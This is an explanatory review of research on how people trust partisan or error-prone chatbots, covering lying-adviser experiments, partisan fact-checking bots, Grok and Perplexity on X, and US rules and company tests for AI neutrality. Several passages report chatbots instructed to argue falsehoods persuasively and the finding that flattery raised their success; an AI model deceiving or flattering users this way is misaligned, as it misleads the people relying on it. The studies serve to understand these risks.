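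Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually one of OpenAI's language models, instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. The first four conversations gave it a track record, because it argued for the correct answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table gives the share of people who ended up choosing the chatbot's answer to the fifth question.

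| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback after each answer | Chatbot always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 of 420 students) | One the person was sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
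| 3 (97 of 420 students) | One the person was sure about and had right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People followed the always-right chatbot much more than the always-wrong one when they got feedback, but without feedback the chatbot's record made no detectable difference. The always-wrong chatbot did slightly better in the last row, but a gap of 10 points among 97 people could easily be chance.

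The third experiment is the strictest test because the researchers assigned feedback at random and chose a fifth question on which the participant was right and, on average, 95% sure. Among participants who got no feedback and had just heard four wrong answers from the chatbot, it persuaded nearly half to abandon their correct answer to the fifth question.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. The results on questions people were unsure about fit this conclusion, since a chatbot with no confirmed record persuaded about nine in ten people. On questions people were sure about, feedback seems to have both lowered and raised trust. It cut the always-wrong chatbot's success from 48% to 21% and raised the always-right one's from 38% to 67%.

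Feedback didn't always undo a chatbot's influence, either. In the first experiment, people learned four times in a row that the chatbot had been wrong, rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, and still adopted its next answer 61% of the time. They had little idea of the answer themselves, so switching at random would have led them to adopt it about 40% of the time.

People in the dot experiments, by contrast, could pick out good advisers without feedback, probably because agreement was a better guide to an adviser's accuracy. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each person had been sure of all four answers but right about only two. Every chatbot therefore agreed with two of the answers and disagreed with two. Someone who judged the chatbot by agreement, even on questions she felt sure about, would have given the always-right and always-wrong versions the same score.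 In the dot experiments, people were right 71% of the time and heard from each adviser far more often, so agreement gave them more evidence about each adviser.

The students without feedback noticed some of the falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the chatbot persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. Yet those who had resisted the false answers were no more sceptical of the chatbot by the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. Similarly, people who accepted fact-checks on headlines continued to trust the source, though the students had only their own judgement to rely on.

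Their own judgement was also a weak defence. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the truth gave a chatbot almost no advantage over arguing for a falsehood when the other person was 50% confident, and an advantage of about 17 percentage points when the person was 90% confident. So people could resist falsehoods mainly on subjects they already felt they knew, and they usually ask about other subjects. Even when people were at least 90% confident, 45% of their answers were wrong, although the researchers had picked questions that mislead people.

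Much of the chatbot's influence came from its arguments. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint stating the chatbot's answer. Without feedback, 19% adopted the answer if the hints had always been right and 16% if they had always been wrong, less than half the rate for conversations. A chatbot that argues for its answer may therefore persuade people despite a record of errors that would lead them to reject the answer alone.

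### Human advisers and flattery

The fourth experiment compared chatbots with people. Jones and colleagues recruited adults online. Some discussed the questions with GPT-5, and others with a fellow participant who had to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and the human advisers persuaded 50%.

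The chatbot's record also mattered more than a human adviser's. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People may expect a machine to keep behaving as it has. Good records may also have helped the human advisers less because they explained correct answers badly. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. They were ordinary participants who had struggled with the same questions, so an expert might have gained more from a good record.

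If seeing an adviser's record generally lowers people's trust in chatbots more than in human advisers, chatbots also benefit more when users can't see that record. This is an inference, because everyone in the fourth experiment received feedback.

Jones and colleagues also studied what made the conversations persuasive. They had a language model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations, after checking its labels against their own. Flattery was the tactic most clearly linked with success. When the chatbot's first message flattered the participant, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for features of the participant's opening message, such as whether it expressed disagreement. If half of participants would have switched without flattery, that would mean about 71% switching with it.

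The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so the chatbot may have flattered people who already seemed open to its view. A chatbot also doesn't need flattery to persuade people. On matched questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations and its predecessor GPT-4.5 in 40%, yet GPT-5 was highly persuasive. But a user who thinks of a chatbot as a friend would probably get both flattery and agreement from it, and she might find it hard to tell which one made her trust it.

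### What this implies for a chatbot on the user's side

None of these advisers had a party label, and none of the questions to chatbots were about politics. Jones and colleagues doubt that their results extend to subjects on which people hold strong views tied to their identity. Their chatbots also lied because they were told to, whereas ordinary errors are accidental. All five conversations took place in one sitting. Applying the findings to a chatbot that someone sees as a political ally therefore takes some inference.

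The safest inference is that when users don't see a friendly chatbot's mistakes, it can keep its influence without their forgiveness. If the colleague had said nothing, the chatbot would have kept its starting advantage with the voter. But a neutral chatbot would also have kept her trust, since Jones and colleagues' always-wrong chatbots stayed persuasive without having a side. On this reasoning, the friendly chatbot's lead over a neutral one is only the lead it started with.

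The lead is less certain to grow. Suppose a friendly chatbot and an opposing one are each right 70% of the time on political questions, but the friendly one agrees with a voter 80% of the time and the opposing one 45%. If she judges their answers by her own opinions, her trust will settle near 0.80 for the friendly one and 0.45 for the other. In the learning model with real feedback, more answers closed the gap between sources, whereas here they would make her more confident in a difference in accuracy that doesn't exist. She would also trust the opposing chatbot less each time it correctly contradicted her.

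A party label could weaken this effect, because it gives her another explanation for the agreement. A careful user who knows that a chatbot shares her politics should expect it to agree with her, and should learn little when it does. Agreement from the opposing chatbot should impress her more. Nobody told Pescetelli and Yeung's participants that an adviser shared their biases. It is uncertain whether people who know that a chatbot is like-minded discount its agreement. If they don't, a label that leads them to choose such a chatbot will also lead them to treat its repeated agreement as evidence that they chose well.

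## Wrong answers from a chatbot on the user's side

Most experiments with AI vary either a chatbot's side or its accuracy. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT was biased against them but didn't change how often it was right. Jones and colleagues had chatbots argue for false answers but didn't give them a political side. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) comes closest to testing both together. The researchers gave 705 Americans fact-checking chatbots that leaned left or right and were sometimes wrong.

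### A left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker

He and colleagues built both chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They gave one hidden instructions to reflect a left-leaning ideology and the other a right-leaning one, and they limited each chatbot's web searches to outlets that a published media bias chart placed on its side. Each chatbot had to begin with a verdict (True, False or Unverifiable), explain it in under 300 words and cite at least three outlets from its own side. Where possible, it also had to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes, which helped both chatbots stay fairly accurate.

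The researchers used 132 recent political headlines, half true and half false. Beforehand, 356 other people rated how good each headline would be for Democrats or Republicans if it were true, so the researchers could include equal numbers favoring each party.

In the first study, 412 people rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale. They then checked four headlines with a left-leaning chatbot and four with a right-leaning one, in random order, and rated each headline again. They saw a list of outlets that each chatbot used, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left-leaning one and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. Coloured badges showed the leaning of each source cited, but nobody told participants which side the chatbots were on. In the second study, 293 people saw the same lists, picked one chatbot and used it for all eight headlines.

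At the end, participants placed themselves and the chatbots they had used on seven-point political scales. He and colleagues defined *perceived political distance* as the absolute difference between the two positions:

distance from chatbot = |user's own position − position where the user places the chatbot|

If the voter puts herself at 6 and her chatbot at 5, the distance is 1. Her colleague, who puts himself at 2 and also puts the chatbot at 5, has a distance of 3. The researchers converted the headline ratings to a seven-point scale and measured each headline's distance from the reader in the same way, so a distant headline is politically unwelcome to the reader.

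### Wrong verdicts changed people's minds too

The table shows the average change in people's trust in a headline after they had checked it.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True (right) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False (right) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
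| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about a point, a quarter of the scale's range. The harm was as large as the benefit of a correct verdict.

Chatbots were less successful at raising trust in false headlines. Trust rose by only 0.45 and 0.27 points, and the second increase was barely statistically significant. These increases were smaller even though people trusted the false headlines less to begin with, which left more room for trust to rise. Probably either people had some sense that the headlines were wrong, or the chatbots had weaker evidence to offer for them.

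An earlier test of a chatbot with no political side found less benefit from its fact-checks than He and colleagues did. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found that ChatGPT caught 90% of false headlines but didn't make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. He and colleagues note that it called only 15% of the true headlines true. They attribute the difference between the studies partly to that version of ChatGPT having no web search, and partly to participants seeing screenshots of its answers instead of talking to it. Both teams found that wrong verdicts can change what people believe.

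### When the chatbot's side mattered

Which side the chatbot was on made little difference. In the first study, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the researchers had designed the chatbot to share the participant's politics (Cliff's delta = 0.11). If we picked one rating change from each group at random, the change after a like-minded chatbot would be larger 11 percentage points more often than it would be smaller. For false headlines, perceived distance from the chatbot had no significant effect in either study.

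The exception was true headlines that the reader didn't want to hear. In the first study's statistical model, each extra step of distance between the reader and the chatbot changed the rise in trust by 0.099 − 0.051 × the headline's distance from the reader. This is almost zero for a headline two steps away and about −0.1 for one four steps away. If these coefficients are in rating points, as the model implies, a chatbot four steps from the reader would raise trust in the more distant headline by about 0.4 points less than a chatbot that shared the reader's position. That is a substantial loss, since a correct verdict raised trust in true headlines by 0.93 on average.

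The linear trend doesn't show which chatbots account for the gap. He and colleagues also sorted the chatbots into three groups by perceived distance. For unwelcome true headlines, the most distant chatbots raised trust less than the middle group did (Cliff's delta = 0.27). The closest chatbots didn't differ significantly from either group. This looks like an out-group penalty without an in-group bonus, as in some of the experiments with corrections on Twitter.

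Even the penalty may be partly an illusion, because people judged the chatbots' politics only after using them. Someone who had just rejected an unwelcome verdict might have decided that the chatbot was biased, and so rated its politics as further from their own. The political side that the researchers gave the chatbots doesn't have this problem, and it had only the tiny effect described above. The second study didn't find the exception again, but most participants there had chosen a chatbot close to their own politics, so there were few distant chatbots to compare.

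The second study did find an effect of the headline's politics. He and colleagues report that trust in false headlines fell less when the headline suited the reader's politics, which would fit the evidence that people keep believing claims they like. But their coefficient, +0.157 for each step of distance, would mean that trust fell less for unwelcome headlines. That could happen if people already distrusted those headlines so much that their ratings had little room to fall. Relying on this result in either direction would be unwise.

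### Why these errors can't settle the question

The voter found out that her chatbot was wrong and then asked it something else. Participants in He and colleagues' experiment also got wrong answers from a chatbot, but the researchers told them which headlines were true only after the experiment, so they had no chance to forgive the chatbot or turn against it. The experiment also measured trust in the headline, so it can't show whether people would have believed the chatbot's next answer.

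The errors were also rare. The left-leaning chatbot correctly labelled about 90% of headlines, and the right-leaning one between 80% and 91%, depending on the study and on whether the headlines were true. The published significance tests imply roughly 400 plainly wrong verdicts in about 5,600 fact-checks, or four for every seven participants. About 270 of these came from the first study, where people used both chatbots. Dividing those by type of headline and by whether the chatbot was friendly leaves perhaps 50 in each group. A direct comparison of errors from friendly and unfriendly chatbots would probably have missed a modest difference, and the main statistical model doesn't make that comparison. It estimates a single effect of distance across all verdicts, most of which were right.

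The researchers also did not assign the errors at random. The chatbots usually gave the same verdict each time someone asked about the same headline, so their mistakes were concentrated on particular headlines. The available evidence on those headlines may have been misleading, and a person searching without a chatbot might have been fooled too. The right-leaning chatbot made somewhat more mistakes, so for conservatives the chatbot on their side was usually the less accurate one. Jones and colleagues avoided such problems by telling the chatbot which answer to argue for.

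The experiment is good evidence for the narrower claim that people who don't know a verdict is wrong are likely to accept it, even from a chatbot on the other side.

### Who chose which chatbot

When people could choose, politics mattered much more. In the second study, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. But 75.4% of moderates also chose the left-leaning chatbot, perhaps because its list of outlets looked more reliable to most people. Liberals were 13 percentage points more likely than moderates to choose the chatbot on their side, and conservatives were 40 points more likely, so conservatives seem to have been more partisan in this choice.

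The study offered no neutral chatbot. Some people who chose a friendly fact-checker might have chosen a balanced one instead, so these figures may overstate how much people want a partisan chatbot. In Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes his research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, which found that Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans preferred the reverse, but both liked neutral answers most.

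People also sort themselves by party when choosing among real AI models, even when they are paid for accurate answers. In a companion experiment reported in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026), 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then picked one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later task that paid for accuracy.

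People ended up with different models, but the payment doesn't show that they were putting their party ahead of accuracy. They may have believed that the model they associated with their side was more accurate, just as Democrats in Zhang and Rand's experiment on headlines believed that their own party's voters were more accurate.

About 71% of participants also went back to a model they had chosen before, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked one of four at random. The published estimates imply that about 77% of those who saw the models' real names went back, against about 65% of those who saw neutral labels. Participants may have returned because a model gave good answers, so returning doesn't show that they forgave its mistakes. But a brand name seems to make people slightly more likely to stay with a model, which would give a friendly chatbot more chances to be believed after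 a mistake.

### Grok and Perplexity as referees on X

On X, Elon Musk's social network, users can tag a chatbot in a reply and ask it to check someone's post. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected all 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests sent this way to Grok and Perplexity's chatbot between February and September 2025. These requests were 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The news site Indicator reports that "grok is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

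In posts about the results, Rand said Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate Republican accounts' posts as inaccurate. A Republican who asks Grok to check posts may therefore hear quite often that someone on his own side is wrong. Some research on fact-checkers suggests that people find a source more convincing when it criticises its own side. If so, Grok could be better placed than Perplexity to correct Republicans.

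The bots were far from perfect. On a sample of 100 posts, 54.5% of Grok's ratings and 57.7% of Perplexity's agreed with those of human fact-checkers. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, so a bot that matched them as well as they matched each other would have scored about 64%. The version of Grok-4 that software developers use did reach that level. According to Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, the bots also rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had judged misleading. (Community Notes is X's own system, in which users write corrections and vote on them.)

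These scores look much worse than the 80–91% in He and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks were different. He and colleagues took their false headlines from fact-checking sites and let the chatbots search those sites, so the right answer was often already online. Users on X ask about new and ambiguous posts, many of which no one has checked. Professional fact-checkers also disagree with each other, so it can be hard for a user to establish that a chatbot has made a mistake, and a loyal user can often find a respectable source that agrees with the chatbot.

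Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading an AI fact-check moved people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When participants knew a fact-check came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently. Naming Perplexity caused no such split. Trust in Grok also differed sharply by party.

This is clearer evidence for a source cue than He and colleagues found, perhaps because Grok has a famous owner and a political reputation. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had only just started using their chatbots and had to infer their politics from a list of outlets. The Grok split could come from Republicans giving it extra trust, Democrats discounting it, or both. It also concerns single fact-checks, so it shows a difference in how readily people believe Grok at first but doesn't show how they would treat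 it after a mistake.

Records of real use can't easily fill that gap, because few people seem to ask a chatbot often enough to learn how reliable it is and decide whether to keep believing it. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 requests to Grok on X from the three months after its launch there. Only 17.8% of the requests were to verify something, and 76.8% of users appeared just once. The second figure probably overstates the share of people who asked only once, because the researchers drew a random sample of Grok's replies, and someone who had asked five times could easily appear in it once.

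### Why the choice could matter more than the persuasion

Two chatbots that give the same verdict have similar effects on a user, whichever side they are on. When their verdicts conflict, which chatbot the user talks to determines what they believe.

Averages from He and colleagues give a rough idea of the difference. Suppose the voter and her colleague each ask their own chatbot about the same true headline. Hers wrongly calls it false, and her trust in it falls by 0.96 points. His correctly calls it true, and his trust rises by 0.93. If they started with equal trust, their ratings are now 1.9 points apart on a five-point scale. For a false headline, the gap would be 1.2 points. The two gaps average about 1.6 points, nearly four times the 0.4 points of trust that a distant chatbot lost on unwelcome true headlines.

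How often this happens depends on how often chatbots contradict each other. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one called it true and the other false. At that rate, choosing one chatbot over the other would change trust by about 0.2 points per post on average (13.6% of 1.6), with the change concentrated in the few posts where they contradict each other. This average is probably too high for ordinary questions, since posts that users ask both chatbots about are likely to be contentious. Many of the contradictions will also have nothing to do with politics.

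Someone who uses only one chatbot doesn't see these clashes. The voter learned of the error because her colleague had a different source. If they had both used her chatbot, they might have agreed on the wrong figure. If they had each used their own and never spoken, neither would have known they disagreed.

Sorting could also make chatbots more partisan over time. Companies refine their models using feedback from users, so a model with mostly Republican users may learn to give answers that Republicans like, which then attracts more Republicans. Törnberg and colleagues tested whether feedback changes a model's answers in this way by training one copy of a model on simulated feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and another copy on simulated feedback from a 90% Republican audience. Across three families of models, the two copies gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of survey questions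 that they hadn't seen in training and on which the parties differ widely. On average, the differences went in the expected political direction.

They then simulated the whole cycle with 5,000 users and four models. In each round, a model moves a fraction *η* of the way towards its users' average opinion and a fraction *λ* of the way back towards the political centre. If its users' average opinion stays at *f*, the model settles at *ηf*/(*η* + *λ*). With the main simulation's values of 0.05 and 0.01, that is five-sixths of the way from the centre to its users' average opinion. With a stronger pull to the centre (*λ* = 0.05), it is halfway. The models in the main simulation drifted apart because each model's users also became more one-sided as it moved.

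Neither the simulation nor the companion experiment shows that real chatbots are drifting apart. The simulated audiences were far more divided than the users in the experiment, and companies can combine feedback from all their users or ignore much of it. But if a chatbot did drift towards its users, its mistakes would increasingly be ones they wanted to believe and were unlikely to check.

### The experiment that is still missing

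No published experiment appears to have randomly varied both a chatbot's side and its accuracy. The table shows what the closest ones did.

| Experiment | Chatbot's side | Chatbot's accuracy | Did users learn of errors? | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Varied by a warning | Not varied | No | Belief in an economic claim |
| Kim and colleagues | Varied by a party label | Not varied | No | Feelings about the parties |
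| Jones and colleagues | None | Varied | Some did | Whether people took its next answer |
| He and colleagues | Varied by sources and instructions | Errors arose by themselves | Only at the end | Trust in a headline |

In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues found that people's trust in AI fell when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them. To a user who is sure she is right, disagreement looks like an error even when the chatbot is correct. Loyalty may therefore protect a friendly chatbot from losing trust less than one would expect, and the chatbot could even lose trust for correctly telling its users something unwelcome.

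*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports an experiment on who corrects a chatbot's mistake. A social chatbot called Drew, which had no political side, gave people false information. The correction then came from Drew itself, a web page or a second chatbot presented as an expert. All three reduced belief in the false claim equally well, but people corrected by Drew rated Drew about 0.6 standard deviations higher for both trustworthiness and expertise than the others did. In the voter's case, a colleague exposed the chatbot's mistake. If the chatbot had corrected the crime figure itself, she might have trusted it more the next day, regardless of its politics. An experiment on partisan chatbots would have to use the same source of correction for every group, or researchers could mistake this effect for forgiveness.

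The missing experiment would give people a chatbot that seemed to be on their side, on the other side or on neither, and would randomly vary how often it was wrong. It would tell some users about the errors, then measure both how they rated the chatbot and whether they accepted its next answer. Suppose a bad record cut a neutral chatbot's success from 67% to 21%, as it did with feedback in Jones and colleagues' third experiment, but cut a friendly chatbot's only to 32%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this 11-point difference, researchers would need about 530 people in each of four groups (friendly or neutral, always right or always wrong), or more than 2,100 in total. Adding an opposing chatbot would bring the total to about 3,200. Jones and colleagues had 420 people in that experiment, spread over eight groups.

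The chatbot would also have to make some errors that favor the user's party and some that embarrass it, so that researchers could tell loyalty to the chatbot from dislike of unwelcome corrections.

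## What the evidence implies for rules that AI be neutral

Without waiting for the missing experiment, the United States government has set rules about the politics of the AI it buys, and the largest AI companies have published their own policies and tests. Most of these rules call for both truth and neutrality, but the companies' tests of political bias measure only neutrality.

### What the US government asks of the AI it buys

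President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on 23 July 2025, allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality, which requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't bend its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

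The second principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, with a large exception for judgments that the user asks for or can easily find out about. Vendors can comply by disclosing, for example, the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation.

The order could itself be accused of bias, because it lists critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism among the ideas that distort AI but lists no comparable ideas from the right. A Democrat who reads it may well conclude that a "neutral" model is one that Republicans like.

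The order covers only what the government buys. Its first section states that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market, so the order affects the voter's chatbot only if its maker sells the same model to an agency.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the principles into purchasing guidance in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model and its test results, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies that want more can ask for system prompts, details of content filters, features that make the model cite its sources, and the results of bias tests, such as those using pairs of prompts on political topics. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless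 OMB extends it.

Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, objected that vendors can evaluate themselves under this guidance and that agencies face little pressure to examine existing contracts.

The newest rule comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government. Its March 2026 draft required "a neutral, nonpartisan tool" and repeated the order's reference to DEI, according to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other firms still objected to a revised draft that summer, and the "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed terms, as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

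GSA then removed most of that language, including the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final clause, which requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. The government keeps the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and to stop using a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

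The clause doesn't replace the order or OMB's guidance, but it shifts the emphasis from ideology to accuracy. It also partly addresses Hickok's point, since the government can now run its own tests. It is less clear how the government will score bias, because GSA left room for "other factors determined by the Government".

### How the companies measure neutrality

The three companies with the best-known published tests all use one AI model to grade another's answers, but each company tests for different things.

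| Company | What the test compares | What counts as bias |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answers to five versions of a question, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative | Opinions given as the model's own, one-sided coverage, dismissing or inflaming the user, unjustified refusals |
| Anthropic | Answers to two opposite requests on one topic | Unequal depth, engagement or evidence |
| xAI | Answers to a comparison asked both ways round | A difference in tone, even where the facts are identical |

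*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. One neutral question is what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, and the angry conservative version begins by saying that the country is being invaded. The grader scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. The two older models had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but worse on angry ones, and angry liberal questions biased their answers more than angry conservative ones did.

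OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. It could be up to 1% if one response in 100 were political, or up to 10% if one in 1,000 were.

Anthropic's test, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), uses 1,350 pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and the other for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated even-handed on 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 on 96%, two Claude models on 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 on 89% and Meta's Llama 4 on 66%. All of these models are at least about a year old.

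A Claude model did the grading, so it could have favored Anthropic's models, but it ranked two rivals above them. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade the same pairs of answers, the two graders agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Graders that agree can still make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

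Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) tests for what it calls soft bias. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives the example of asking whether conservatives are more violent than liberals, then the reverse. A grader gives each pair of answers 0 for no difference in sentiment, 0.5 for some and 1 for a significant one. Grok 4 averaged 0.36, so between 36% and 72% of the pairs showed a difference, depending on how many scored 1 rather than 0.5. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* of July 2026 adds a test of "epistemic bias", and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has a section on factuality.

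xAI's main safeguard against bias in Grok 4 was its system prompt, which a company can rewrite overnight. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the different prompts that xAI had used over time, and found that the changes had pushed its answers towards conservative positions, according to The Decoder. Between the May and July 2025 versions, more than half of the answers moved to the right, as Brookings notes. One July prompt, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, told Grok to look for sources "representing all parties" and to assume that viewpoints taken from the media were biased. The first half of that is a neutrality rule. The second would lead a chatbot to discount newspapers however accurate they were.

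xAI publishes its system prompts, which probably made the newspaper's test possible. This is a point in favour of the disclosure that the order accepts from vendors: it didn't prevent the changes, but it let outsiders measure them.

### Balance, appearance and truth

A balanced answer treats competing views alike, an answer with perceived neutrality looks balanced to its readers, and an accurate answer is true. Anthropic's pairs measure balance, and none of the three company tests in the table scores accuracy. One of the character traits Anthropic has trained Claude on concerns perceived neutrality. It has Claude try to answer so that nobody could "identify me as being a conservative nor liberal".

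Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall found that both parties liked neutral answers best. They also studied whether AI models appear neutral. In their survey, mentioned earlier, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models made by eight companies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw a milder left-leaning slant in seven companies' models.

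Democrats and Republicans both saw a slant to the left, the same direction Aldahoul and colleagues found when they compared models' policy answers with those of ordinary voters. If people simply felt that any chatbot was against them, Democrats would have seen a slant to the right, so the impression was probably not just partisan grievance.

Company reputations were a poor guide to how slanted raters found the answers. Raters saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. They ranked xAI's models second, and Democrats and Republicans agreed on this. Musk nevertheless described a later model, Grok 4.5, as "maximally truth-seeking" in Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026).

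Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then instructed the models to take a neutral stance. People rated the new answers as less biased and higher in quality, trusted them more, and were more willing to use the model that wrote them. On the death penalty, one of Alibaba's models had recommended abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and concluded that the states remain divided.

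This is good evidence that a simple instruction can make a chatbot look fairer to people across the spectrum. It is weaker evidence about influence, because people rated answers they had read, and nobody measured whether the answers changed their minds about the death penalty. An answer that lays out both sides may earn more trust because it doesn't try to persuade anyone. People can also agree on the facts about the death penalty and still disagree about it.

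Factual questions are harder to handle this way. Suppose a Republican asks whether large numbers of illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 election. The accurate answer is that investigators found no evidence that they did. This sounds like the Democratic position to someone who has heard Republican politicians claim the opposite, and a panel of voters might well rate it as left-leaning. A chatbot could be rated more neutral if it replied that some people have raised serious concerns and others dispute them, but that answer would leave the reader worse informed. ChatGPT moved in this direction when Bisbee and colleagues' extreme conservative characters asked the question, though it still went on to give the finding.

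The same thing can happen to a Democrat who asks whether limits on rent increases improve the supply of affordable housing. Most academic economists think they don't, and a chatbot that reports this may look conservative.

Anthropic's measure of even-handedness could also penalize honest answers, because it compares the strength of evidence in the two answers. If one prompt asks for the research behind a true claim and the other for the research behind a false one, an honest model will offer much less evidence in the second answer and could lose marks for it. Harrison reports that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall planned to study questions with clear facts next. Hall suspects that people may see bias even in a matter-of-fact tone.

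### When taking a side pays

One practical argument for neutrality is that a partisan AI puts off more people than it wins over. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured a 28% out-group penalty, which can be used to work out when this would be true.

Suppose half of an AI's users belong to each party, and a neutral AI moves each user's belief by an amount *E*. An AI that takes a side moves its opponents by 0.72*E*, because it loses 28%. It moves its own side by (1 + *b*)*E*, where *b* is the in-group bonus. Its average effect is

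[(1 + *b*)*E* + 0.72*E*] / 2 = (0.86 + *b*/2)*E*

This exceeds *E* only if *b* exceeds 0.28. So when the two camps are equal, a partisan AI is more persuasive overall only if the bonus on its own side is larger than the penalty on the other.

The AI needs a smaller bonus if it attracts more users from its own side. If a share *p* of its users are on its side, the bonus it needs is 0.28 × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

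| Share of users on the AI's side | Bonus needed to match a neutral AI |
|---|---|
| 50% | 28% |
| 60% | 19% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 7% |
| 90% | 3% |

Nobody has measured the bonus for chatbots on the same scale as the penalty, but the nearest evidence suggests it is small. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the closest chatbots did no better than those at a middle distance. In the one by Kim and colleagues, chatbots from the user's own party changed users' positions no more than chatbots from the other party did. Neither experiment was a clean test. A bonus of 28% therefore looks unlikely, and a bonus of 3% or 7% would be too small for most of these experiments to detect. A general-purpose chatbot probably loses influence by taking a side, while one that serves a single party's supporters may not lose any.

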